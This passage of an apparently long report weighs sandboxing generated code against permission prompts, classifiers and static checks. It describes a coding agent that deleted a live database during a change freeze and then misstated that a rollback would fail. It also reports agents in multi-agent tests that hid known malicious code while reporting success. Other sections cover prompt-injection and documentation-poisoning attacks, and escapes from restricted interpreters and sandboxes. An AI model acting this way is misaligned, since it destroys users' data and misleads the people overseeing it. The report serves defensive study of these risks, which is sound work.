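None of these studies measures all four checks on the same programs. A direct comparison would need several hundred programs written by current coding models, with each result labeled right or wrong and any error traced to the specification, the data or the programming. Researchers could then run every check on every program and record the resources it uses, which errors it catches and its false alarms. They should record the specific errors because two checks that each catch 60% of errors would catch 84% together if their misses were independent, but only 60% if they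 caught the same errors.

The best check to pay for depends mostly on what causes the errors. If most come from incomplete specifications, developers should choose tests based on the conversation, or have the reasoning model read the code. If most come from programming mistakes, a second program that uses a different method would be better.

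## The case for always isolating generated code

Most checks on a coding model's result happen after the program has run. A test can catch a wrong median, but it can't restore a file the program deleted or take back a password it sent to another computer.

An operating system normally gives a program the same access as the user account that starts it. A script that only needs to calculate a median could therefore also read the user's saved passwords, delete their photographs or contact any website. The model that wrote the script may have made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions, and often nobody reads the script before it runs. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies on the security of AI coding tools, describes how the most independent kinds of agent run commands without step-by-step approval,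 so that a person sees at most the finished result.

A sandbox removes any access the task doesn't need. Approval and filtering work only if a person or program recognises the harmful code, whereas a sandbox limits all code run inside it.

The argument for isolating every program, and not only the suspicious ones, is that small risks add up. If each program has a chance *p* of doing serious harm, the chance that at least one of *n* programs does so is

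1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one will do so reaches 39% after 5,000 programs, or 50 days for an agent that runs 100 a day. Isolation is worth using when *pL* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of harm per program, *L* is the loss isolation would prevent, and *c* is its cost per program. At the same risk, preventing a $20,000 loss justifies spending up to $2 per program. The cost *c* includes the value of any useful work the program can no longer do because it can't reach a file or website.

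The size of *p* depends on what could go wrong, mainly accidental mistakes, references to packages that don't exist, and text written by an attacker.

### Mistakes without an attacker

In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) trained a small Llama model to solve code-breaking puzzles. The model could send code to a Python server up to four times per puzzle. It earned a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0.5 for code that ran without an error. In one case, its code tried to put every six-character string into a list. The server had no memory limit, so the code ran until the container ran out of memory and crashed.

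ASCII, the basic English character set, has 95 printable characters, which gives 95<sup>6</sup>, or about 735 billion, six-character strings. The characters alone would fill about 4.4 terabytes, and Python needs several times more to store them as separate strings. The program would have used almost no memory if it had tested the strings one at a time.

Trying every possibility is a normal way to break a weak cipher, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands would probably have let the program through. A memory limit would have stopped it. Muzsai and colleagues recommend running generated code in a container with memory limits, time limits and a list of permitted instructions.

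A mistake can do much more damage when the code can reach live data. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day he discovered the agent had deleted a live company database during a freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then wrongly stated that restoring an earlier version wouldn't work. Lemkin recovered the data himself.

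Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible", in a post quoted by NDTV. The company began separating development databases from those used by live products.

Before this change, the main protection was the freeze, which was only an instruction that the agent could disobey. An agent with access only to a development copy can't delete the live data. However, an ordinary container would not have helped if it had held the live database's password, so isolation has to cover passwords and network connections as well as files.

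A few days later, Google's Gemini CLI deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, a user who was experimenting with it, according to the blogger Jack Vanlightly. These cases show that serious mistakes happen without an attacker, but not how often.

### Packages that don't exist

Most programs use *packages*, collections of code that other people have published. Python programs can install them by name from PyPI, the main public registry for Python, and JavaScript programs use a similar one called npm. Models sometimes invent package names. If nobody has registered an invented name, installing it fails harmlessly. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name for free. An attacker can ask models many programming questions, collect the names they invent and upload malicious packages under them. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*.

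Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes an early demonstration by the researcher Bar Lanyado, who put 2,500 programming questions to several models and noted the package names they repeatedly invented. He then published a harmless package under one of those names, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Some of these downloads may have come from automated systems that copy or scan the registry.

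*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) examined 576,000 pieces of code generated by 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries that November.

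| Model | Package mentions with an invented name (%) | Responses with at least one invented name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0 | 2.2 |

GPT-5.4-mini gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions, which lowers its figure in the last column. The best model here was no better than the best one from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, which invented 3.6% of its names. But DeepSeek's open model now does about as well as the commercial ones.

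All five models invented 104 of the same package names. A malicious package published under one of these names could therefore reach users of several companies' models, although the registries block some of the names. Churilov estimates that searching for invented names on this scale costs about $1,160.

So far, few people seem to have taken advantage of this. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%), and at least one of those packages contained malware. If the models suggest registered names as often as the other invented names, about 1 package mention in 2,000 would lead to a package registered after the model invented its name. Most of these packages aren't known to be malicious. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

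The risk is higher with small models that people run on their own computers. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, including some with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and found that 24.7% of their Python package names were invented. The rate fell to 11.5% when the models were given relevant retrieved text before writing the code.

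A wrong package name is dangerous when it belongs to a real package. If the package doesn't exist, the installation fails anyway, so having the harness check for existence first adds no protection. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names produced by small local models already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI. Churilov's rates exclude these names because they cover only names that didn't exist when the model wrote them.

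A stricter harness could install only packages from an approved list, though this would block some useful ones. If a malicious package still got through, a sandbox would limit what its code could access, but the package could still give the program a wrong answer.

### From a web page to running code

Retrieving documentation makes models invent fewer package names, but it gives attackers a way to influence the code. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) planted altered documents in a collection that coding models searched for help. For popular libraries such as matplotlib, the models recommended the attacker's package more than half the time. The attack could work even when only 0.01% of the collection was altered.

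The underlying weakness is that a model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. As Jha and colleagues explain, nothing in that sequence enforces a difference between the user's instructions and text from a file or website. In a split design, an attacker's text could end up as running code like this:

1. The reasoning model opens a web page to answer the user's question. An attacker wrote part of the page.
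2. The attacker's text enters the reasoning model's context. It might look like a routine problem report with a suggested fix.
3. The reasoning model accepts the fix as part of the task and writes a request for the coding model.
4. The coding model receives the request from the reasoning model, whose requests it normally carries out. It never sees the web page.
5. The coding model writes or fetches the program, and the harness runs it with all the rights of the execution environment.

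Security researchers have long called this the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program uses its legitimate access on behalf of someone who doesn't have it.

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested such attacks on three frameworks for building multi-agent systems: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. A typical system had separate agents for reading files, browsing the web, writing code and running it. In most of the systems, an *orchestrator*, which has much the same role as a reasoning model, chose which agent to call next.

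In the main test, the user asked the system to look at a web page. The page led the system to a file with a false error report, meant to make it run malicious code. The code would have given an outsider control of the computer, but the researchers changed the systems to stop and record the attempt instead of running it. They attacked each combination of system and model 60 times, and the table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

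| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, orchestrator with a task list | 58 | 88 | 88 | 33 | 67 |
| AutoGen, simpler orchestrator | 65 | 98 | 78 | 38 | 70 |
| AutoGen, agents in a fixed order | 73 | 100 | 73 | 60 | 77 |
| CrewAI | 62 | 43 | not tested | not tested | 53 |
| MetaGPT | 90 | 88 | 14 | 2 | 49 |

The last column is the plain mean of each row. For every system except CrewAI, the paper reports a lower average, between 45% and 64%, which doesn't match its results for the individual models.

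GPT-4o refused 72% of direct requests to run malicious code and did not run the code in any of those tests. But it ran the code in 58% to 90% of the attempts in the table. Its refusal training evidently gave little protection when the request looked like a step in an ordinary task.

Sometimes an agent noticed the danger and the system went ahead anyway. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised that the code was malicious and added warnings to it, but reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning the problem. The orchestrator then told the coding agent to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some, and the agent that runs code executed it.

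These models date from 2024, and newer ones may resist such attacks better. The study is still good evidence that a system can behave unsafely even when each of its agents behaves safely.

### Does a split make this better or worse?

A split design can help by denying the reasoning model access to the command line and giving the coding model's programs only the files for one subtask. A malicious program given only the order file could read the orders, but it couldn't reach the user's email or passwords.

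A split can also do harm, because the coding model doesn't have access to the source of an instruction. In an integrated design, the model that writes the code has both the user's request and the web page in its context, so it can at least detect that only the page mentions a certain program. In a split design, the reasoning model may paraphrase the attacker's instruction, which removes the signs that it came from the web page.

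Sending the coding model the full trace would show it where a request came from, but would also expose it to the attacker's original text. Alternatively, the harness could label each part of a request as coming from the user, a file or a website, but this is difficult when the reasoning model combines several sources in one sentence.

Handing code to a separate model improves security if that model's environment has few rights. If the environment has the same rights as the user, the split probably makes matters worse, because it hides the source of an instruction and doesn't limit the damage. Triedman and colleagues didn't try the same attacks on a single agent, so their results can't confirm this.

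### Can the coding model refuse?

Isolation would matter less if coding models reliably refused harmful requests. In *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines*, Ge, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how often coding agents refuse risky operations, such as deleting files or changing system settings, using a benchmark with 25 scenarios. Some requests supplied the code to run, while others described the operation in words. They ran each test in a new container and judged the outcome by the commands and file changes, since an agent's reply may not match what it did.

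They first asked for each operation directly. If that failed, they presented the same operation as part of routine testing or debugging. If that also failed, they revised the request. The table shows how often two commercial agents carried out the operation.

| Agent and model | Form of the request | Asked directly (%) | Presented as routine work (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.1 | Code | 79.7 | 96.7 |
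| Codex CLI, GPT-5.1 | Description | 80.4 | 100.0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 69.8 | 92.5 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Description | 61.4 | 86.9 |

Judging by the exact percentages, two rows, Codex CLI with descriptions and Claude Code with code, seem to cover only about 50 operations each. The last column reflects several attempts per operation, so it shows what a persistent attacker could achieve rather than how a typical request would go.

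Direct requests are harder to interpret. A user may have a good reason to delete a file or change a setting on their own computer, and an agent that always refused would be irritating. The agent can't always tell a sensible request from a harmful one, because the difference may depend on who is asking and why. A coding model in a split design has even less information to judge by, since every request comes from the reasoning model and most look like routine work.

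Both models date from late 2025, and their successors may refuse more often. But refusal would have to become extremely reliable to replace isolation. If a model refused 99% of harmful requests, an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

Other defences try to detect injected instructions or train models to ignore them. Jha and colleagues point out that this is particularly difficult in programming, because documentation legitimately contains instructions, such as the command for installing a package. Isolation avoids this problem because it limits the consequences of an attack without having to detect it. However, according to the survey, researchers have mostly tested such system-level defences on general tasks and not on software projects.

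### A working directory is not a sandbox

Early software for building applications on language models sometimes ran the models' output without isolation. In April 2023, the US National Vulnerability Database published a record, CVE-2023-29374, for a flaw in the popular toolkit LangChain. One of LangChain's components answered mathematical questions much as PAL does, by having a model write Python and then running it with `exec`, a Python function that runs any text as a program. Someone who could influence the question could therefore get the application to run unrelated code.

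Modern harnesses often have more safeguards, but some of these protect only against accidents. In *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, Wu, Wang and Fan (2026) had models write programs to simulate electricity grids. Their harness gives each program its own working directory, redirects output files there, replaces calls that would open a window or browser, and stops programs that take too long. Wu, Wang and Fan state that these measures do not form a security boundary.

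A working directory is only where a program looks for files and saves them by default. The program can still open a file elsewhere by giving its full path, as long as the user account has permission. The harness also sets no limits on network access, memory or which folders a program can use. It runs the benchmark programs inside its own process, so they have the same permissions as the harness.

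Wu, Wang and Fan list four ways running generated code can cause harm. The table adds an example of each and what isolation could do about it.

| Source of harm | Example | Effect of isolation |
|---|---|---|
| The program has all the rights of its execution environment | It reads confidential grid data and sends it elsewhere | Limits which data and websites it can reach |
| The program changes files or settings | It overwrites a model of the grid that other programs use | Keeps the changes inside the sandbox |
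| Someone relies on a wrong result | It simulates the wrong part of the grid, and an operator acts on the number | None |
| Retrieved documentation influences the code | An attacker's text adds a harmful command | Limits what the command can do |

Isolation can't prevent silent errors, which need checks or expert review. For the other three, the researchers recommend these measures:

- Run the code in a container or virtual machine, with network access off by default.
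- Let each job write only to its own temporary folder.
- Limit processor time, memory and total running time.
- Before running a program, reject any calls to functions outside the simulation library's approved list.
- Record the source and version of all documentation that goes into a prompt.

A program without network access couldn't download an invented package or send stolen data to an attacker. An agent that manages a database, like Replit's, still needs to connect to one. It is safest to give the agent a copy of the database and have a person or a separate program apply the tested changes to the live one.

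## The case for running code directly, with checks

Working on a copy isn't always practical. A developer might ask an agent to find out why a program fails on their own computer, install a missing package and send the fix to a shared repository. The agent then needs the real files, the network and a credential for the repository, which a sandbox would normally withhold. Anthropic's 2026 post *How we contain Claude across products* mostly argues for isolation, but accepts that coding agents are of limited use without access to the user's files, command line and network.

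Isolation also takes effort. On Linux, Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code needs two extra packages. *Claude Code Sandbox*, the software company makandra's notes for its developers, warns that the sandbox makes one folder of their web applications read-only, which can interfere with merging changes. It also describes connecting to a database on the same machine as "a bit tricky". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring.

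Delay is a weaker objection to using containers. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) puts a new container's start time at 200 to 500 milliseconds, or about 50 if the system keeps some containers ready. A mid-sized model takes 300 to 800 milliseconds to respond, so a ready container adds little.

Much generated code is also too simple to need a container. The oxygen calculation, for example, takes a few numbers and returns one. It needs no files, packages or network, so an interpreter without access to any of these could run it.

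People who run code directly usually rely on a person's approval, on inspecting the code before it runs, or on an interpreter that blocks most of the language's features.

### Asking the user

Before carrying out an action the model requests, the harness checks it against a list of rules. It runs what the rules allow, refuses what they forbid, and shows the user a permission prompt for anything else. Claude Code originally let the agent read files but asked before letting it change a file, run a command or use the network. By the time of Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), it also allowed a few safe commands without asking, such as `echo`, which only prints text. Users can add their own rules so that the harness doesn't ask about the same thing again.

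The best argument for permission prompts is that the user may have information a sandbox lacks, such as whether a folder called `orders_old` is rubbish or the only backup. Also, most Claude Code users are developers who can read a command and judge its risk.

In Anthropic's usage data, users approve about 93% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic also found that people pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows.

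*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. Of those who answered the question, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look harder at riskier requests (those to write, delete or gain extra privileges).

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action and found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools. The habit was almost as common among developers who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code (61%) as among the rest (67%). It was more common among those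 who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%), and a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each group used agents. The developers were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true rates could be higher.

Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's task.

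One problem is that approval prompts often show too little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 analysis of approval systems, most prompts in commercial products contain only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, a short command that looks routine but runs whatever `setup.py` contains. Of the 290 reports in that study, 31 involved uninformative prompts like this and 80 involved users who had switched prompts off.

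Showing developers the effect of an action may help. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected *diffs*, line-by-line displays of changes, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to live systems without scrutiny. These developers may just be more careful in general, though.

A sandbox can also make human approval more useful, because a user who gets fewer requests has more time for each one. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, the number of permission prompts fell by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that stayed inside the sandbox.

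Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. Supervising this way can work when an agent gradually goes off course, but it is less useful against a single command that deletes a database in a second.

### Letting a model approve

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, which works as follows.

1. The harness runs searches and file reads without a check. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the developer can review them later.
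2. For nearly everything else, including commands and web requests, the classifier makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking.
3. If it would block the action, it looks at the same information again and reasons at length before deciding.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the harness stops the agent and asks the user.

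The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's requested actions. The harness leaves out web pages and other tool outputs, which might contain an attacker's text. It also leaves out the agent's own explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve something dangerous.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' work, 1,000 invented attempts to send data to outsiders, and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised.

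| Stage | Ordinary actions blocked (%) | Overeager actions missed (%) | Data theft missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| With the second look | 0.4 | 17 | 5.7 |

The second look removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Somebody had refused or flagged each of those actions, so the test leaves out any that nobody noticed.

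In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

In a split design, the main agent's request takes the place of the user's message inside the subagent, so every task looks authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the request before handing it over, while it can still compare the request with the user's own words. It also reviews the subagent's actions before the result comes back, but this second check only adds a warning.

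A classifier this good would greatly reduce the value of adding isolation. In the earlier example of a possible $20,000 loss, isolation was worth up to $2 per program. If a classifier stops 83% of the harm, that figure falls to 34 cents. Over 5,000 programs, the chance of at least one serious loss falls from 39% to about 8%.

The calculation assumes that the classifier is equally good at stopping every kind of harm, which is doubtful. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that included, among routine steps, an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic describes the auto mode classifier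 as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a substitute for the sandbox.

### Inspecting the code first

A harness can also inspect a program without running it, which is called *static analysis*. It first parses the code into a *syntax tree*, a diagram of the program's structure. For the program that finds the median order value, the tree would include a call that opens a file, a comparison that removes cancelled orders and a call that takes the median. The harness searches the tree for risky operations, such as deleting files, contacting a website or starting another program. Unlike a person, it applies the same rules to every program, however many it checks.

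Maloyan's "Commit Boundary" algorithm combines inspection with other safeguards:

1. Parse the program, and reject it if it isn't valid code.
2. Give it a risk score from its use of system calls, files and the network, typically with 50 to 100 rules.
3. If the score is above a threshold, ask a person for approval, or block the program if nobody is available.
4. Run the program in a container with limits on time, memory and network access.
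5. Check the output, record what happened and return the result.

Even programs with low scores run in the container. In this design, inspection determines when to involve a person, but the code still needs to be isolated.

In Maloyan's tests, a security module that includes Commit Boundary reduced the share of successful attacks from 53.7% to 12.4%. The tests covered 847 scenarios involving the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The module has five other defences, so the result doesn't show how much inspection or the container contributed.

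No inspection can correctly predict what every program will do. Suppose a scanner could always tell whether a program will delete a file. Someone could then write a program that runs the scanner on its own code and deletes a file only if the scanner predicts that it won't, so either prediction would be wrong. The argument is closely related to Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. In practice, a scanner must either let some harmful programs through or reject some harmless ones.

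Ordinary programs are also hard to judge from their code alone, because their effects often depend on things outside it. A program might delete everything in a folder whose name it reads from a settings file. The syntax tree is the same whether that folder holds temporary files or the company's accounts. A call that updates a database looks the same whether it runs on a test copy or the live database.

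A scanner also has to account for how the harness treats each command. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) built a scanner for coding agents' settings files. It flagged rules that approved any use of `find`, a search command, because `find` can also start other programs. But Claude Code doesn't apply such rules when `find` is used that way. A second program, which the researchers had written to check the scanner, had the same error. Correcting the error removed 62 findings.

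### Interpreters that refuse most of a language

A restricted interpreter runs only the operations on an allowed list, so it blocks any operation that nobody thought about. A scanner that checks code for forbidden operations would miss such an operation.

*STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for Python, developed at the bank Capital One. The system parses a program into a syntax tree and checks the tree against an allowed subset of the language. It then works through the tree one operation at a time, running a controlled version of each. For `x = 1 + 3`, it evaluates the two numbers, adds them and stores the result, checking its limits as it goes. If it refuses any of the code, another model explains the problem so that the coding model can rewrite the program.

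In the safety tests, programs could use basic arithmetic, loops, functions and eight standard libraries, including those for mathematics and random numbers. They could not open files or use the network. STELP also limited them to 100,000 repetitions of a loop and 200 milliseconds in total. The oxygen and median calculations would both fit within these limits, but the harness would have to supply the orders for the median as a list because the program couldn't open the order file.

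The researchers tested three things.

STELP gave the expected output on all 361 programs tested. The researchers chose these programs because they were compatible with the allowed subset, so the result doesn't show how many ordinary programs would run.

Researchers had a model add flaws to 164 harmless programs, which produced 470 unsafe versions after human review. STELP stopped all the unsafe versions and ran 98.1% of the harmless programs. CodeShield, a static scanner from Meta, stopped 68% of the unsafe versions and allowed 93% of the harmless programs.

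The design of this comparison favours STELP. The researchers gave it only the permissions that the harmless programs needed, then tested it on those same programs. The unsafe versions also covered 12 kinds of flaw, and according to the paper, CodeShield is designed to handle only two of them.

The reasons for stopping the unsafe programs are more informative:

| Why STELP stopped the program | Programs |
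|---|---|
| It called a function that wasn't on the list | 311 |
| It contained a loop written to run forever | 70 |
| It imported a library that wasn't on the list | 22 |
| It ran out of time | 19 |
| Other limits and errors | 48 |

The lists of allowed functions and libraries account for 71% of the cases, so most of the protection came from restricting what the programs could use. Of the 19 programs that ran out of time, some deadlocked, meaning that parts of the program waited for each other indefinitely, and some looped endlessly. STELP found these only by running them. The rule against loops written to run forever also blocks loops that would end, because programmers often put an instruction inside such a loop to stop it.

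STELP added a median of 0.19 milliseconds and a mean of 4.93 milliseconds across 262 programs. The slowest program took an extra 520 milliseconds, which would have exceeded the time limit in the safety tests. For short calculations, STELP is much faster than even a ready container, although users would hardly notice the difference.

A more widely available example is smolagents, a library from the AI company Hugging Face for building agents that act by writing Python. Its local interpreter allows only the libraries the developer lists and caps the number of operations. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, an early guide to the library, reports that the company had never seen the interpreter damage a user's system, but warns that it is "not watertight". For example, if a developer allows an image library, a program could save thousands of pictures and fill the disk. The current reference,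 *Python code executors*, states that the local interpreter "is not a security sandbox" and recommends remote execution for untrusted code.

OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how an attacker could use prompt injection to make an agent write code that escapes the interpreter. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026) describes another escape, in version 1.14.0, rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity. Python code can reach a forbidden function by many indirect routes, and the interpreter has to block every one. The interpreter also runs inside the agent's process, so a program that escapes gains all of that process's permissions.

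Williams (2025), in *Autonomous AI Agents*, an article for the security company NCC Group, considers restricted Python suitable for logic, mathematics and calls to approved tools, but warns that developers can undo the restrictions by allowing powerful libraries. A restricted interpreter is a good choice for calculations on data that the harness supplies, but much less suitable for the work that makes people want to run code directly, because that work needs files, packages and a network.

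### What frameworks and developers do

Frameworks often leave isolation to the developer. According to the early smolagents guide, agents ran generated code in the user's own environment by default, through the library's restricted interpreter. Developers who wanted a remote sandbox had to select it and set up an account.

Agno's *Coding Agents*, a guide to another agent framework, includes an example that confines the agent's file operations to one folder and allows only the `python3` command, which can run any Python program. Agno warns that the folder setting limits only file paths, and that the process keeps the host's environment, network access and permissions. For untrusted code, it recommends a container, virtual machine or remote sandbox.

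Some developers also approve whole classes of commands in advance. Kapner and colleagues found 2,660 agent set-ups in public code repositories. Of these, 67 (2.5%) had settings that granted broad rights to run commands, such as permission to run any Python program. Files with instructions for a particular task granted broad rights in 101 set-ups (3.8%). In total, 165 set-ups (6.2%) had at least one of the two. The study covered only files published with the code, so it missed any rules that developers keep on their own machines.

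The number of developers who run agents with no isolation at all is harder to establish. The closest evidence is a survey by Wu and colleagues, which found that 53% restrict what their agents can access, 63% require approval or warnings before risky actions and 20% log or audit what their agents do. A restriction could be anything from a separate virtual machine to a rule against opening one folder, so the share using a sandbox may be well below 53%.

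An agent with a broad approval rule can still be confined. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) includes a settings file for Claude Code that approves every shell command in advance, but the file also blocks the agent's web tools, forbids download commands such as `curl`, and turns on the sandbox. The rule against `curl` wouldn't stop a Python program from opening its own connection, so keeping the agent off the web depends mainly on the sandbox.

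## How far isolation holds, and what it leaves open

Even people who run generated code directly often use a sandbox as a backup to their other checks. How much the sandbox protects them depends on what separates the code from the rest of the machine and on which files, websites and passwords the code can use.

### Kinds of sandbox

A program can open a file or contact a website only through the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. Each request it makes to the kernel is a *system call*. The kernel controls the whole machine, so a program that exploits a kernel bug may be able to escape its sandbox. The main kinds of sandbox differ largely in how much of the kernel the code can reach.

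The simplest kind of sandbox limits an ordinary process with rules that the kernel enforces, such as a ban on opening files outside one folder. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes such a sandbox, which is designed for coding agents and needs no administrator rights. But the code still uses the machine's real kernel, so a bug in any system call that the rules allow could let it escape the sandbox. The developers of gVisor, a rival system, describe such code as "only one system call away from host compromise".

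A container gives the code its own view of the file system and running programs, but it shares the machine's kernel with every other container. The software that runs containers often has high privileges and access to most of the kernel's system calls (Google Cloud, *GKE Sandbox*). One kernel bug can therefore put all the containers on a machine at risk (*Tracekit Box*, 2026).

gVisor puts a second kernel between the code and the real one. This second kernel is an ordinary program that imitates Linux. If the code asks for its own process number, for instance, gVisor answers from its own list and the real kernel never receives the request. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both kernels, which share no code. The drawback is that a program can't use any Linux feature that gVisor's developers haven't rebuilt.

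A virtual machine runs its own kernel, and the processor's hardware isolates it from the host. Ordinary virtual machines are slow to start and use a lot of memory, so Amazon built Firecracker, which runs small ones called *microVMs*. Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) reports that Firecracker has 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, a common alternative. Firecracker omits features such as USB and displays, which leaves fewer places for bugs. One server can create up to 150 microVMs a second.

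WebAssembly is a compact program format that runs in browsers and on servers. A WebAssembly program can use only its own block of memory and the functions its host supplies, so it can't make system calls directly. This suits small calculations, but many Python data packages contain parts written in other languages, which won't run in WebAssembly until someone compiles them for it.

| Kind | Start-up time | What could let the code out |
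|---|---|---|
| Process limits | About 6 ms for Sandlock, 30 ms for older tools | A kernel bug, or rules that allow too much |
| Container (Docker) | About 300 ms | A kernel bug |
| gVisor | About 200 ms | Bugs in both gVisor and the real kernel |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | About 100 ms | A bug in the software that manages the virtual machine |
| WebAssembly | About a fifth of Docker's in the slowest cases | A bug in the software that runs it, or a host function that allows too much |

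The first four times come from Wang and Zheng, who developed Sandlock. AWS gives a similar figure for Firecracker, under 125 ms on one type of server. gVisor's time looks short because people often start it through Docker, and gVisor's *Performance Guide* attributes most of the delay in that case to Docker itself. The WebAssembly comparison comes from *Kirin* (2026), which timed a program that only had to respond to a request.

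None of these boundaries fully protects against *side channels*, in which one program infers another's secrets from how they share a processor. gVisor's *Security Model* leaves that defence to the host machine, and warns that using virtualisation hardware doesn't by itself make a system more secure.

### Speed and convenience

Isolation can also slow a program after it starts. Under gVisor, pure calculation runs at full speed, but programs that make many system calls, open many files or use the network heavily run more slowly. Data pipelines, which most of the code a coding model would write for the order file would resemble, should slow down little or not at all, according to gVisor's *Production guide*. gVisor (2021) reported that the overhead at Ant, a Chinese financial technology company, was below 1% for 70% of applications and below 3% for another 25%, after engineers had worked on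 the bottlenecks.

Loading packages usually takes much longer than setting up the isolation boundary. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container with three large Python packages on a machine that had no copy of them. It was ready after 17.4 seconds, 15.0 of which were spent downloading and unpacking the packages. When the packages were already on disk, importing one took 1.0 to 7.3 seconds. This import delay has little to do with isolation, because code that runs directly also has to import its packages.

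A *snapshot* avoids most of the wait. The system imports the packages once, saves the contents of the sandbox's memory, and starts later sandboxes from that copy. Sivaraman and colleagues estimate the time until the code can run as

*T* = 0.32 + 0.0031*S* + *R*,

where *T* is in seconds, *S* is the size of the packages in the snapshot in megabytes, and *R* is the time needed to import any packages the snapshot lacks. A 100 MB snapshot takes about 0.63 seconds to restore. If the program also needs XGBoost, a machine-learning package that takes 0.7 seconds to import, the total is about 1.3 seconds. Putting every package in one snapshot would make *R* zero but *S* very large, so their system keeps several small snapshots and picks the fastest for each program. It starts programs 3 to 22 times faster than existing methods that use the same amount of storage.

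Developers can't easily predict which packages a coding model will need. In 30.8% of 6,833 agent sessions, the agent imported new packages after its first program. This tempts developers to leave the network open so that the agent can install any package.

Inconvenience may be a bigger drawback of sandboxing than delay. *SideKernel* (2026) tested five microVM sandboxes on 23 things a coding agent might need to do. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19 tests, while the other three each passed 12. The ranking means little, because the researchers built SideKernel and designed the tests, and the sandboxes have different intended uses. But even the best two failed four tests each, and a developer might get around any of those failures by turning the sandbox off.

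### Network, files and credentials

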